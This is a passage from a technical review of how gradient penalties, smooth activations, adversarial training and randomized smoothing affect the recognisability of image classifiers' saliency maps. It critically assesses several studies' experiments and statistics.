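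On MNIST, people identified 16.4 per cent of the altered digits from the penalised network as the target digit, compared with 2.0 per cent for the normal network and none for the distilled one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3, 40.0 and 1.7 per cent. Eleven people judged 30 images each, so these percentages come from only 330 judgements, or about 55 for each network on each dataset. The difference between the penalised and normal networks is therefore about nine images against one on MNIST, and three or four images on SVHN.

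The researchers also counted how often a network's mistake was "reasonable", meaning that the participant had named the target as a plausible answer or found the image unrecognisable. The penalised network did better here too. On MNIST, 41.8 per cent of its mistakes were reasonable, against 26.0 per cent for the normal network, and on SVHN the figures were 81.5 and 63.3 per cent. The paper's p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes, 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN, both miss the usual threshold of 0.05. They do not apply to the share of images that fooled people. Because unrecognisable images count as reasonable mistakes, an attack that ruins the image also raises the network's score.

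The MNIST result has another possible explanation. The attack keeps changing pixels until the network predicts the target digit, so it may change more of them when the network is harder to fool. The resulting images could look more like the target digit simply because less of the original remains. Comparing images with the same number of altered pixels would separate this effect from a difference in the quality of the gradients.

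The participants' comments matched the quantitative results. All of them wrote that the penalised network's images differed clearly from the others, and one described the changes as "more intentional". But the participants did not rate any saliency maps, and the study did not include adversarially trained networks. Its penalised networks had also trained for only four epochs, and with a different penalty from the one in the main experiments. This penalty applied to the input gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output. In the main experiments, it was slightly less effective against attacks than penalising the loss gradient, and it sometimes made training unstable.

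### Penalties on all class scores

Later researchers extended the penalty from the loss to all the network's outputs. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, and a Jacobian penalty adds up the squares of all its entries. In the one-weight example above, a penalty on the logit is w², so the model cannot reduce it by becoming more confident. However, a penalty on logits also suppresses harmless changes shared by all logits. With 1,000 classes, computing the full table would also take a lot of computation, so researchers use random projections to estimate the sum of squares.

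In *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) combined a Jacobian penalty with a selective version of Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty. Their method, J-SIGR, computes a saliency map from a slightly noisy copy of the image. It then penalises the loss gradient only at pixels whose value in this map is at or below a threshold, so the network can remain sensitive to the pixels the map marks as important. Liu and colleagues define the Jacobian using the output probabilities but elsewhere describe it using the logits. The choice matters because a network can make its probabilities less sensitive to the input by becoming more confident.

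J-SIGR also trains the saliency map to look like the photograph. A small added layer turns the gradient into a picture, and a second network learns to tell these pictures from real images. The classifier and the added layer learn to fool the second network, as in a generative adversarial network. Liu and colleagues show maps that resemble the images more than an adversarially trained network's maps do, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But because resemblance was a training target, the resemblance does not show that smaller gradients make maps recognisable.

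Liu and colleagues' evidence from people is also weak. They describe a study with the same design as Ross and Doshi-Velez's, again with 11 participants, and report that images from J-SIGR fooled people 20.2 per cent of the time on MNIST. Their figures for the distilled network and the ordinarily penalised network match those from 2017 to the decimal, so they seem to have taken them from the earlier paper. If so, they are comparing different groups of people. J-SIGR's lead over the 16.4 per cent from 2017 would also be only about two images in a group of 55.

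There are also reasons to doubt the robustness results. Liu and colleagues report 57.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters the image over several steps. But a second table, apparently for the same network, gives 53.7 per cent for PGD and 57.6 per cent for a single-step attack. They also found that accuracy under PGD stopped falling once the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, and took this as evidence that the defence is genuine. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, however, such an attack can turn every photograph the same uniform grey, which should reduce accuracy to about 10 per cent. An accuracy well above that would mean that the attack had failed to find harmful changes, perhaps because the gradients were misleading, in which case a saliency map drawn from them would be misleading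 too.

### Smooth activation functions

Gradient penalties had long done worse than adversarial training on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) traced much of this gap to the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. Many earlier networks used ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while modern vision transformers often use smooth alternatives such as GELU.

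They tested this on ResNet50, which normally uses ReLU. They replaced ReLU with GELU in one copy and with SiLU, another smooth function, in a second. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained the networks briefly, including the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or multi-step adversarial training.

With ReLU, the penalised network classified only 16.9 per cent of normal ImageNet images correctly, and 6.8 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With GELU, the figures were 60.3 and 30.0 per cent, and SiLU gave similar results. The activation function made little difference to adversarial training, which reached 31.6 per cent accuracy under attack with ReLU and 32.6 per cent with GELU.

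A single ReLU unit shows why kinks make the penalty hard to optimise. If the unit's output is max(0, wx + b), its slope is w where wx + b is positive and zero elsewhere, so a penalty on the squared slope is either w² or zero. Lowering b far enough would turn the unit off and remove the penalty, but the penalty's gradient does not indicate this, because a tiny change in b almost never changes the slope. The gradient can be used to adjust w, but it gives no information about where the kink should be. With a rounded function, the slope changes gradually as b changes, and the second derivatives in the training step carry that information. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue more generally that the penalty on a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

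The ReLU network failed at the penalty strength needed to match adversarial training, but a weaker penalty may be easier to learn. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or if the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. The researchers suggest that these training choices may have contributed to earlier failures.

### Results on ImageNet

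For their main experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer with smooth activations that had already been trained on ImageNet. They trained it further to minimise

0.8 H + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓH‖₁

The last factor is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives. They set ε to 4/255, the largest change they allowed an attack to make to each pixel value, and σ to 0.225, which accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. To a first approximation, a fast gradient sign attack of size ε would raise the loss by (ε/σ)‖∇ₓH‖₁, so the penalty estimates the attack's effect without altering any image. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* starts from adversarial training and derives an L1 gradient penalty from it.

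The last column of the results table is the correlation between the logarithms of the saliency map and edge strength. Edge strength is the squared local change in brightness at each pixel.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Correlation of map with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.1 | +0.56 |
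| Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 | +0.61 |

The penalised network was trained without altered images, but its accuracy under attack came within five percentage points of an adversarially trained network's. For attacks limited to 1/255, the gap was 0.4 points. Training took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. When the researchers allowed much stronger attacks, the penalised network's accuracy fell steadily towards zero, as it should if the attack works. Misleading gradients are therefore a less likely explanation for this network's robustness than for J-SIGR's.

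The edge correlations are the best evidence here that the penalty itself changes the maps. The penalised and adversarially trained networks have the same average correlation, +0.56 over 10,000 images, so training on altered images is not necessary for this effect. The researchers also found that the two networks' gradients looked alike. The ordinary network's correlation is negative, which means the largest values in its map tend to lie in flat areas such as sky or plain walls. If the map were pure noise, the correlation would be close to zero.

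A map can follow edges without marking the object, however. The edge measure covers the whole photograph, including irrelevant objects in the background, and an edge detector's output would score higher than the maps from any of these networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlines drawn by people, or test whether changing the marked pixels changed the prediction. The correlation cannot establish their claim that the gradients reveal which regions a model uses.

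The researchers trained the network in the last row by rewarding a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a likely class's logit and the image's edges, rather than by penalising the size of the gradient. Under attack, this network was 62 per cent as accurate as the adversarially trained one. They regard this as evidence that the gradient's resemblance to the image directly causes robustness. However, in one failed attempt they aligned the edges with the saliency map, which uses absolute values instead of signed derivatives. Training succeeded, but the network did not become robust. Its gradient switched between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, which taking absolute values hides. A saliency map can therefore follow an object's outline even when the underlying gradient is far from smooth.

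Penalising the size of the gradient also reduced curvature, although a small gradient does not guarantee low curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divided the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction by the size of the loss gradient. This ratio averaged around 10,000 for the ordinary network, with enormous variation between images, and about 2 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained network. But a short distance from the original images, along the path of an attack, gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's saliency maps may therefore be less stable than measurements at the original images suggest.

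The adversarially trained network also had more derivatives very close to zero than the other robust network, almost all of them in the green colour channel. The researchers could not explain this. Doubling the penalty on green slightly reduced both normal accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Smoother activations without a penalty

Smooth activations can change saliency maps even without a gradient penalty. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with versions rounded to different degrees in otherwise identical networks. They trained the networks on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet at two resolutions, using ten random starting points for each experiment. They then measured how much of each map's variation lay in fine detail, such as rapid changes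 between neighbouring pixels. On average, networks with more rounded activations produced maps with less fine detail.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this by linking fine detail in the map to sharp changes in the network's output. By their account, a grainy map can be an accurate picture of a network that responds sharply to individual pixels. Rounding the activation function changes how the network responds, which SmoothGrad does not do. Their measure concerns spatial smoothness, however, so a blurred patch in the wrong place would also count as smooth. Networks with smaller gradients will also seem to have smoother maps unless the researcher first scales all maps to the same total power.

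Work from 2026 has focused on stability instead of recognisability. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, doubt that smoother activations would help vision transformers much, since these already use GELU. They propose larger learning rates instead of explicit curvature penalties, which make training about four times slower. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a Gaussian smoothing filter inside the network, which kept the maps sparse and made them more stable.

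## Smoothing through adversarial training and added noise

A gradient penalty smooths a network by adding a term to its loss. Adversarial training and added noise instead alter the training images, so the network must also give the right answer for the altered copies. For small alterations, adversarial training is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty.

### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

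min over θ of the average, over all training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here L is the loss, x is an image with label y, δ is a change to its pixel values, and ε is the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random change within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back within the budget if the move exceeds it. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 20 steps per image. The network then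 trains on the altered image with its original label. Each update therefore takes 21 backward passes instead of one, but it doesn't need the second derivatives that a gradient penalty requires.

The budget usually limits either the change to each pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.5.

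### From the worst change to a gradient penalty

Close to an image, the loss is almost linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the loss gradient. Suppose an image has three pixel values, with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. Under a per-pixel limit, the worst change moves each value by the full 0.1 in the direction of its derivative's sign, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The loss rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, which is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under a Euclidean limit, the worst change points along the gradient and has length 0.1, so δ is about (0.091, −0.037, 0.018). The loss then rises by 0.1 × √0.30, or about 0.055, which is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

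In general, the rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of a per-pixel limit is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Helland and VanHoudnos (2020), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, put this result back into the training objective, which becomes the average of

L(x) + ε ‖g‖

with the dual norm in the second term. To a first approximation, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of weight ε. The penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used differs in squaring the norm.

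The type of limit affects which derivatives the training suppresses. Ten thousand derivatives of 0.001, scattered over the background, have a Euclidean length of 0.1, the same as a single derivative of 0.1. But their absolute values add up to 10, which is a hundred times larger. A per-pixel budget therefore penalizes scattered small derivatives far more heavily, and these make a map look noisy.

The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot within the budget. Suppose the loss is flat around a training image but starts to rise with a slope of 10 once a pixel value has increased by 0.05. The gradient penalty acts only at the image itself, where the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero even though increasing the pixel value by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A search with a random start can find this slope, and adversarial training will then reduce it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues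 measured a faster rise in gradient and curvature near the original images in their penalised network, which fits this account.

### The first reports of perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. For the ImageNet network, the adversary could change each pixel by only 0.005, or 1.3 levels out of 255. Even so, the network's loss gradients followed edges and other visible features.

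They then followed the gradient further, changing ImageNet pixel values by up to 0.25, or 64 levels. With ordinary networks, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With adversarially trained networks, it often looked like an image of another class, and blending it gradually with the original gave plausible images in between. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real, since they would not expect such images from a network whose misleading gradients merely concealed its weaknesses.

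A simple model in the same paper shows how robust training can clean up a map. One input agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and many other inputs are each only weakly related to it. An ordinary linear classifier pools the weak inputs and is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak input by twice its average value makes them together indicate the wrong label, and accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong input, so it is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the ordinary classifier's map is spread over the weak inputs, while the robust classifier's map is concentrated on the strong one.

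Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. In these cases, the untidy map accurately showed what the ordinary classifier used. Adversarial training made the map cleaner by changing the classifier, which in the simple model also became less accurate.

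### Randomized smoothing

It was not clear from these experiments whether the effect depended on adversarial training in particular. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for it under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging. If f(x) is the original network's list of class probabilities, the smoothed classifier outputs

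f̂(x) = the average of f(x + noise)

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average has to be estimated from random samples, but it comes with a guarantee that adversarial training can't give. If p₁ is the smoothed probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the runner-up, no change with a Euclidean length below

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the prediction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about half a level per pixel value.

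Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. They picked starting images and target classes at random and altered each image in 300 steps to raise the target class's score. At each step, they averaged the gradient of the target logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. The altered image could be up to 40 from the original in Euclidean distance, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 26 levels. The guarantee in the example above covers less than a fiftieth of that distance.

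The altered images took on visible features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one. More noise gave more coherent pictures. The images tended to show a single object at σ = 1, but parts of the object scattered over the image at σ = 0.25. In a further experiment that started from blurry random patterns typical of a class, the results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

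Kaur and colleagues judged all these images by eye, and followed the gradient of the logit instead of the log-probability because the results looked better. Their experiments show that recognisable gradients don't require adversarial training, but don't separate the effect of training on noise from that of averaging over noisy copies. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed. This might suggest that training on noise matters more, but taking 300 steps with different noise also averages much of it out. Separating the two effects would require following the gradient of the noise-trained network without adding noise.

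The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* concluded that greater interpretability seems to be a general property of robust models. A later example is the 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues, whose saliency maps agreed comparatively well with human importance maps.

### How small the budget can be

Aggarwal and colleagues found recognisable gradients in CIFAR-10 networks even at a budget that gave little robustness. The table gives these networks' percentage accuracy, with budgets and attack sizes in levels out of 255.

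| Training budget | Normal images | Attack of 4 levels | Attack of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

At budgets of 1 and 2, the networks lost no accuracy on normal images. The dual norm helps explain how such a small budget can have a visible effect. If the 150,528 derivatives of a 224 by 224 colour image have an average size of 0.001, their absolute values add up to about 150. A change of one level per pixel value would then raise the loss by about 0.59, enough to cut the probability of the true class by almost half. Training against such changes therefore strongly penalizes the derivatives, even though each one is tiny.

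The smallest budget also gave the best results in the bird-localisation test. The network trained with it drew an accurate box around the bird and named the right species for 61.03 per cent of the images. A method designed for this task, which used a slightly different network, achieved a similar 62.29 per cent.

The same paper tested networks on data they had not been trained on. A network trained on photographed house numbers recognised 53.98 per cent of handwritten digits after ordinary training and 75.99 per cent after adversarial training with a budget of one level. Training with weak Gaussian noise gave 74.65 per cent. At the strongest settings, the figures fell to 69.25 per cent for adversarial training and 58.20 per cent for noise. When networks were transferred between two sets of handwritten digits, training with the largest adversarial budget did slightly worse than ordinary training.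 These results measure transfer to new data, not the quality of the saliency maps, but they suggest that mild smoothing changes which features a network learns and that noise can cause some of the same changes.

### Shape and texture

Zhang and Zhu investigated what adversarially trained networks respond to. For each of three sets of photographs, they trained nine ResNet18s adversarially and two normally. They stopped one of the normal two early to control for accuracy, because adversarial training makes networks less accurate on normal images. The adversarially trained networks' SmoothGrad maps had sparser scores, mainly on the contours of objects, while the normally trained networks' maps were noisier.

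To check this impression, Zhang and Zhu altered the test images in ways that mostly preserve either shape or texture. One method repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly selected painting, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. They then took the images each network had originally classified correctly and measured the share it still got right. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ordinary network scored 7.25 per cent and the control 7.16 per cent, while the adversarially trained networks scored between 15.07 and 21.05 per cent. The difference was smaller on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs. The ordinary network scored 16.83 per cent, the control 9.75 per cent and the best adversarially trained network 22.53 per cent.

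Cutting images into patches and shuffling them instead keeps the texture and destroys the shape. In most of these tests, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary one. Zhang and Zhu also removed either the fine or the coarse detail from the Caltech-256 images. On images without fine detail, an adversarially trained network classified 71.1 per cent correctly, against 15.8 per cent for the ordinary network. On images without coarse detail, it classified 3.6 per cent correctly, against 16.5 per cent. A network that does not rely on fine detail should also have less of it in its gradient, so these results may explain why the maps look cleaner.

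*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet networks also respond to larger structures and do better than standard networks on repainted photographs. However, blurring the photographs, which removes fine detail, reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network by the same amount. The large advantage that Zhang and Zhu found may therefore depend on the dataset or on the amount of detail removed.

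In the repainting test, the more robust network did not show a stronger preference for shape. On Caltech-256, the network trained against changes of up to one level per pixel classified 22.07 per cent of the repainted images correctly, while the far more robust network trained against changes of up to eight levels classified 19.75 per cent correctly. Zhang and Zhu also trained a network against attacks that slightly shift and bend the image instead of changing each pixel value within a limit. Its maps remained close to those of an ordinary network, and it was no more robust to pixel changes. Adversarial training therefore clears up the maps only if it makes the network less sensitive to the right kind of change. These results do not explain why insensitivity to pixel noise should produce natural-looking gradients.

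### Smoothness and the orientation of the decision boundary

Smoothness alone can't make a gradient recognisable, since a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly smooth and has a blank map. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that a recognisable gradient requires both a smooth output and a correctly oriented decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the network switches from one class to another. The gradient of a linear classifier is perpendicular to this boundary. On their account, the ordinary loss L(x) turns the boundary so that the gradient points towards typical images of a class, and the penalty ε‖g‖ keeps the slope gentle so that a search following the gradient doesn't get stuck far from such images.

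*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed inputs, and shows that robust training brings its gradient closer to the line joining the class averages. Suppose the classes differ in two independent pixel values. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two pixels are equally informative, but the best ordinary classifier gives the second ten times as much weight because its values are ten times smaller. This classifier is right 92 per cent of the time on normal inputs, but only about 1 per cent of the time when an attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.51. The best linear classifier against this attacker gives the first pixel about five times the weight of the second.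 It is right 85 per cent of the time on normal inputs and 69 per cent under attack. Its gradient is about 5 degrees from the line joining the class averages, compared with 79 degrees for the ordinary classifier.

For photographs, the direction from one class average to another can be viewed as an image, the average of one class minus the average of the other. A gradient that points along it may well look like something recognizable. But in this example the robustness requirement turned the boundary, so smoothness and orientation aren't independent properties that training can add separately.

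Helland and VanHoudnos tested their idea by training eight versions of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. For each network, they started with random noise and changed it along the network's gradient towards a target class for 2,048 steps, with no limit on how far the image could change. The ordinarily trained network produced mostly unrecognisable images. Training with a gradient penalty produced recognisable parts, such as tyres, a bird's head or something like antlers. Adversarial training produced the clearest images, including a dog, a deer and a truck. One of the clearest sets came from a network trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step from a random start. Ross and Doshi-Velez's weaker version of the method did not use a random start.

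The experiment also included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds the loss on the original image to a measure of how much the output changes within the budget. With a weight of 6 on the second term, the network was the most robust of all, but its images were less recognisable than those from the other two adversarially trained networks. With a weight of 10,000, the network classified every image as a ship, and following its gradients did not produce a recognisable image.

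This is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers judged the images themselves, and they had no measure of orientation independent of how the network was trained. In their derivation, ordinary training produces the orientation, but in the experiment they count the ordinary network as lacking it. They use the distilled network as an example of smoothness without the right orientation, although Ross and Doshi-Velez had found that distillation left networks just as sensitive to changes in the input. The only remaining example is the network that always answers "ship", which has no useful decision boundary.

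The test of the gradient penalty may also have been unfair. The penalised network was less robust than the adversarially trained ones and less accurate on normal images, but it was a ResNet, and ResNets normally use ReLU, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later showed works badly with such penalties.

### Transformers, vision-language models and text

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The edge measurements on an adversarially trained Swin Transformer showed that the effect also appears in vision transformers. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports it for networks that assign a class to every pixel.

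*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) extended the work to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and the cosine similarity of the two lists measures how well the image and text match. A saliency map for CLIP can therefore show how each pixel affects the match with any phrase. In the ordinary model, a vision transformer, these gradients had no visible connection to the text and showed a blocky pattern, which Ganz and Elad attribute to the way the transformer divides the image into patches.

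Averaging over noisy copies reduced the blocks and made the gradients somewhat more recognisable. Adversarial training worked better. Ganz and Elad altered each image to make it match its caption less well, then trained the image network to restore the match while leaving the text network unchanged. They chose a small Euclidean budget of 1.5, or about one level per pixel value, because of the earlier finding that small budgets are enough and because they feared a larger one would damage what CLIP had learned. The evidence that the gradients improved is again a set of pictures. The model could also produce images from text by changing pixels directly, without a separate image generator. But *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that this method still needs many altered views of the image at each step, which suggests that the gradient from a single view is not informative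 enough for realistic pictures.

More recent work often assumes the effect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to guide the search for realistic image changes that would alter a classifier's decision. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between gradients and robustness more broadly, across 38 systems. These included ordinary image classifiers, vision-language models used as classifiers, and five larger models that answer questions about images in words. For these five, the researchers used the gradient of the loss on the whole written answer.

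Their score measures whether the gradient has edges in the same places as the image. To compute it, the researchers keep only the signs of the derivatives, optionally smooth the result, and mark the strongest edges in both the gradient and the image. They then compare the two edge maps, for instance by dividing twice the number of shared edge pixels by the total number of edge pixels in both maps. With ten images per model, the score and accuracy under attack ranked 83.7 per cent of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement fell substantially when the researchers shuffled the positions of the gradient values, so the score depends on where those values lie.

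For the five question-answering models, agreement was only 73 per cent. Five models make ten pairs, so the method put about seven pairs in the right order, two more than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues chose the one of 4,608 possible settings that spread the models' scores most widely, without using the known ranking. Choosing the setting that best matched the known ranking raised average agreement to 97.8 per cent, but with so many settings and so few models, some of that increase would happen by chance.

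The result shows that the link between robustness and edge-like gradients extends well beyond convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence about whether the gradients show features of a class, because the test images were faces and scenes unrelated to the models' tasks. A gradient could score well by following the edges of a face even if the classifier had no class for faces.

All these models take images as input, even when their output is text. The idea does not carry over directly to text inputs, because words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts as pixel values can. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and researchers can take gradients with respect to those numbers or train against small changes to them. But the resulting gradient is not a picture in which a person could recognise an object. A comparable test for text would have to check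 whether the gradient singles out words that people consider important, which is closer to the ClickMe comparison than to looking at a map.

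## Resemblance to the input image and distance from the decision boundary

A network is robust at an image if the nearest image it classifies differently is far away. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proposed that this distance to the decision boundary explains why the gradients of robust networks resemble the input image. They proved that, for the simplest classifiers, the distance equals a measure of the resemblance.

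### The alignment score of a linear classifier

For an image x and a class score S, the alignment score is

α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖

It equals the cosine similarity of image and gradient, without its sign, multiplied by the norm of the image.

A two-class linear classifier with no bias computes S(x) = w·x and chooses one class if S is positive and the other if it is negative. Its gradient is w everywhere, so α(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖. A change δ brings the image to the boundary if w·(x + δ) = 0, or w·δ = −w·x. Since |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖‖δ‖, the length ‖δ‖ must be at least |w·x| / ‖w‖. The change δ = −(w·x)w / ‖w‖² has exactly this length and reaches the boundary, so the distance to the boundary is α(x).

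With weights (3, 4) and the two-pixel image (1, 2), S is 3 + 8 = 11 and the norm of the weights is 5, so the alignment score is 2.2. The nearest boundary point is (−0.32, 0.24), which is also 2.2 from the image.

Dividing both weights by 100 changes neither the score nor the distance, so for this classifier a smaller gradient does not mean a closer resemblance. Resemblance depends on the gradient's direction. Weights of (4, −3) have the same norm as (3, 4) but are less aligned with the image, so both the score and the distance fall to 0.4.

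### Changing which pixel value counts as zero

Adding 10 to both pixels gives the image (11, 12). If the bias is also set to −70, the output is still 33 + 48 − 70 = 11 and the distance to the boundary is still 2.2, but the alignment score rises to 81/5 = 16.2. Subtracting 1.5 from both original pixels and setting the bias to 10.5 also preserves the output and the distance, but lowers the score to 0.1.

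The saliency map is the same in all three cases, but the score differs because it depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Researchers set this value when they prepare their data. Some keep pixel values between 0 and 1, while others subtract the dataset's average colour. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that shifts, normalisation and the choice of colour space all affect the score. For a classifier with bias b, they show that the distance is at most α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖. In the example with the bias of −70, this limit is 16.2 + 14 = 30.2, which is correct but far above the actual distance of 2.2. They also show that the distance equals the alignment score at a shifted point. Here that point is (2.6, 0.8), which differs from both the original image and the brightened one.

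Like cosine similarity, the score measures resemblance to the whole image, not just the object, so it can favour a gradient that marks a bright background. Etmann and colleagues point out a different problem with the black backgrounds in MNIST. If a classifier uses an empty area as evidence, for instance because an 8 would have a stroke there, the gradient is large in that area but the image is zero. Those pixels add nothing to the inner product but increase the gradient's norm, which lowers the score.

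### Extending the result to networks

A network usually has more than two classes, and its gradient changes from one image to the next. To estimate the distance to the boundary, Etmann and colleagues treat the logits as linear near the image. For the winning class i and a rival j, the estimate is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖

If the winning logit exceeds another class's logit by 4 and the difference between their input gradients has a norm of 2, the boundary between the two classes is about 4/2 = 2 away. The linearised robustness is the smallest of these estimates over all the other classes.

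The distance to the decision boundary depends on the difference between two logits, but a saliency map often shows the gradient of only one. That gradient can change without the boundary moving. Etmann and colleagues therefore define a second score, the binarised alignment, which uses ∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ, where i is the winning class and j is its closest rival.

In a ReLU network without biases, the linearised robustness equals the binarised alignment even though the network is not linear. Doubling all the pixel values in such a network doubles every logit, and it follows that each logit equals x·∇z(x). Biases add a remainder:

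z(x) = x·∇z(x) + β(x)

Here β(x) is the sum of all biases, each multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to it. For example, z = 2 ReLU(3x − 1) has the value 4 and the gradient 6 at x = 1, so the first term is 6 and β(x) is −1 × 2 = −2.

For a network with biases, the linearised robustness is at most the binarised alignment plus an error term that grows with the difference between the two remainders. Using the ordinary alignment score instead adds a second error term, which is large if ∇zᵢ and ∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ point in different directions. A robust network must therefore have either a high alignment score or large error terms, but the proof does not show which.

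### Experiments on digits and photographs

Etmann and colleagues used Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty to train networks of varying robustness. They describe it as penalising the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, the steepest slope of the loss near an image. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with λ between 10 and 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven values of λ between 10⁴ and 10⁷. For each network, they measured the distance from 1,000 validation images to the decision boundary, using three attacks and the linearised estimate.

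Across the ImageNet networks, the median alignment score rose with the median distance from the decision boundary, whichever way the distance was measured. Across the MNIST networks, it rose at first and then levelled off. For individual images within one network, distance and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation in any of the ImageNet networks.

This weakens the explanation considerably. The ImageNet networks differed only in the strength of the penalty, so any two quantities that increase with the penalty rise together. The correlation on MNIST may also come partly from brightness. In a network that behaves as if it had no biases, doubling an image's pixel values doubles both its distance and its alignment score, so brighter digits tend to have higher values of both.

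On ImageNet, the median of x·∇z / ‖∇z‖ was close to zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The median alignment score rose because these values spread further from zero in both directions.

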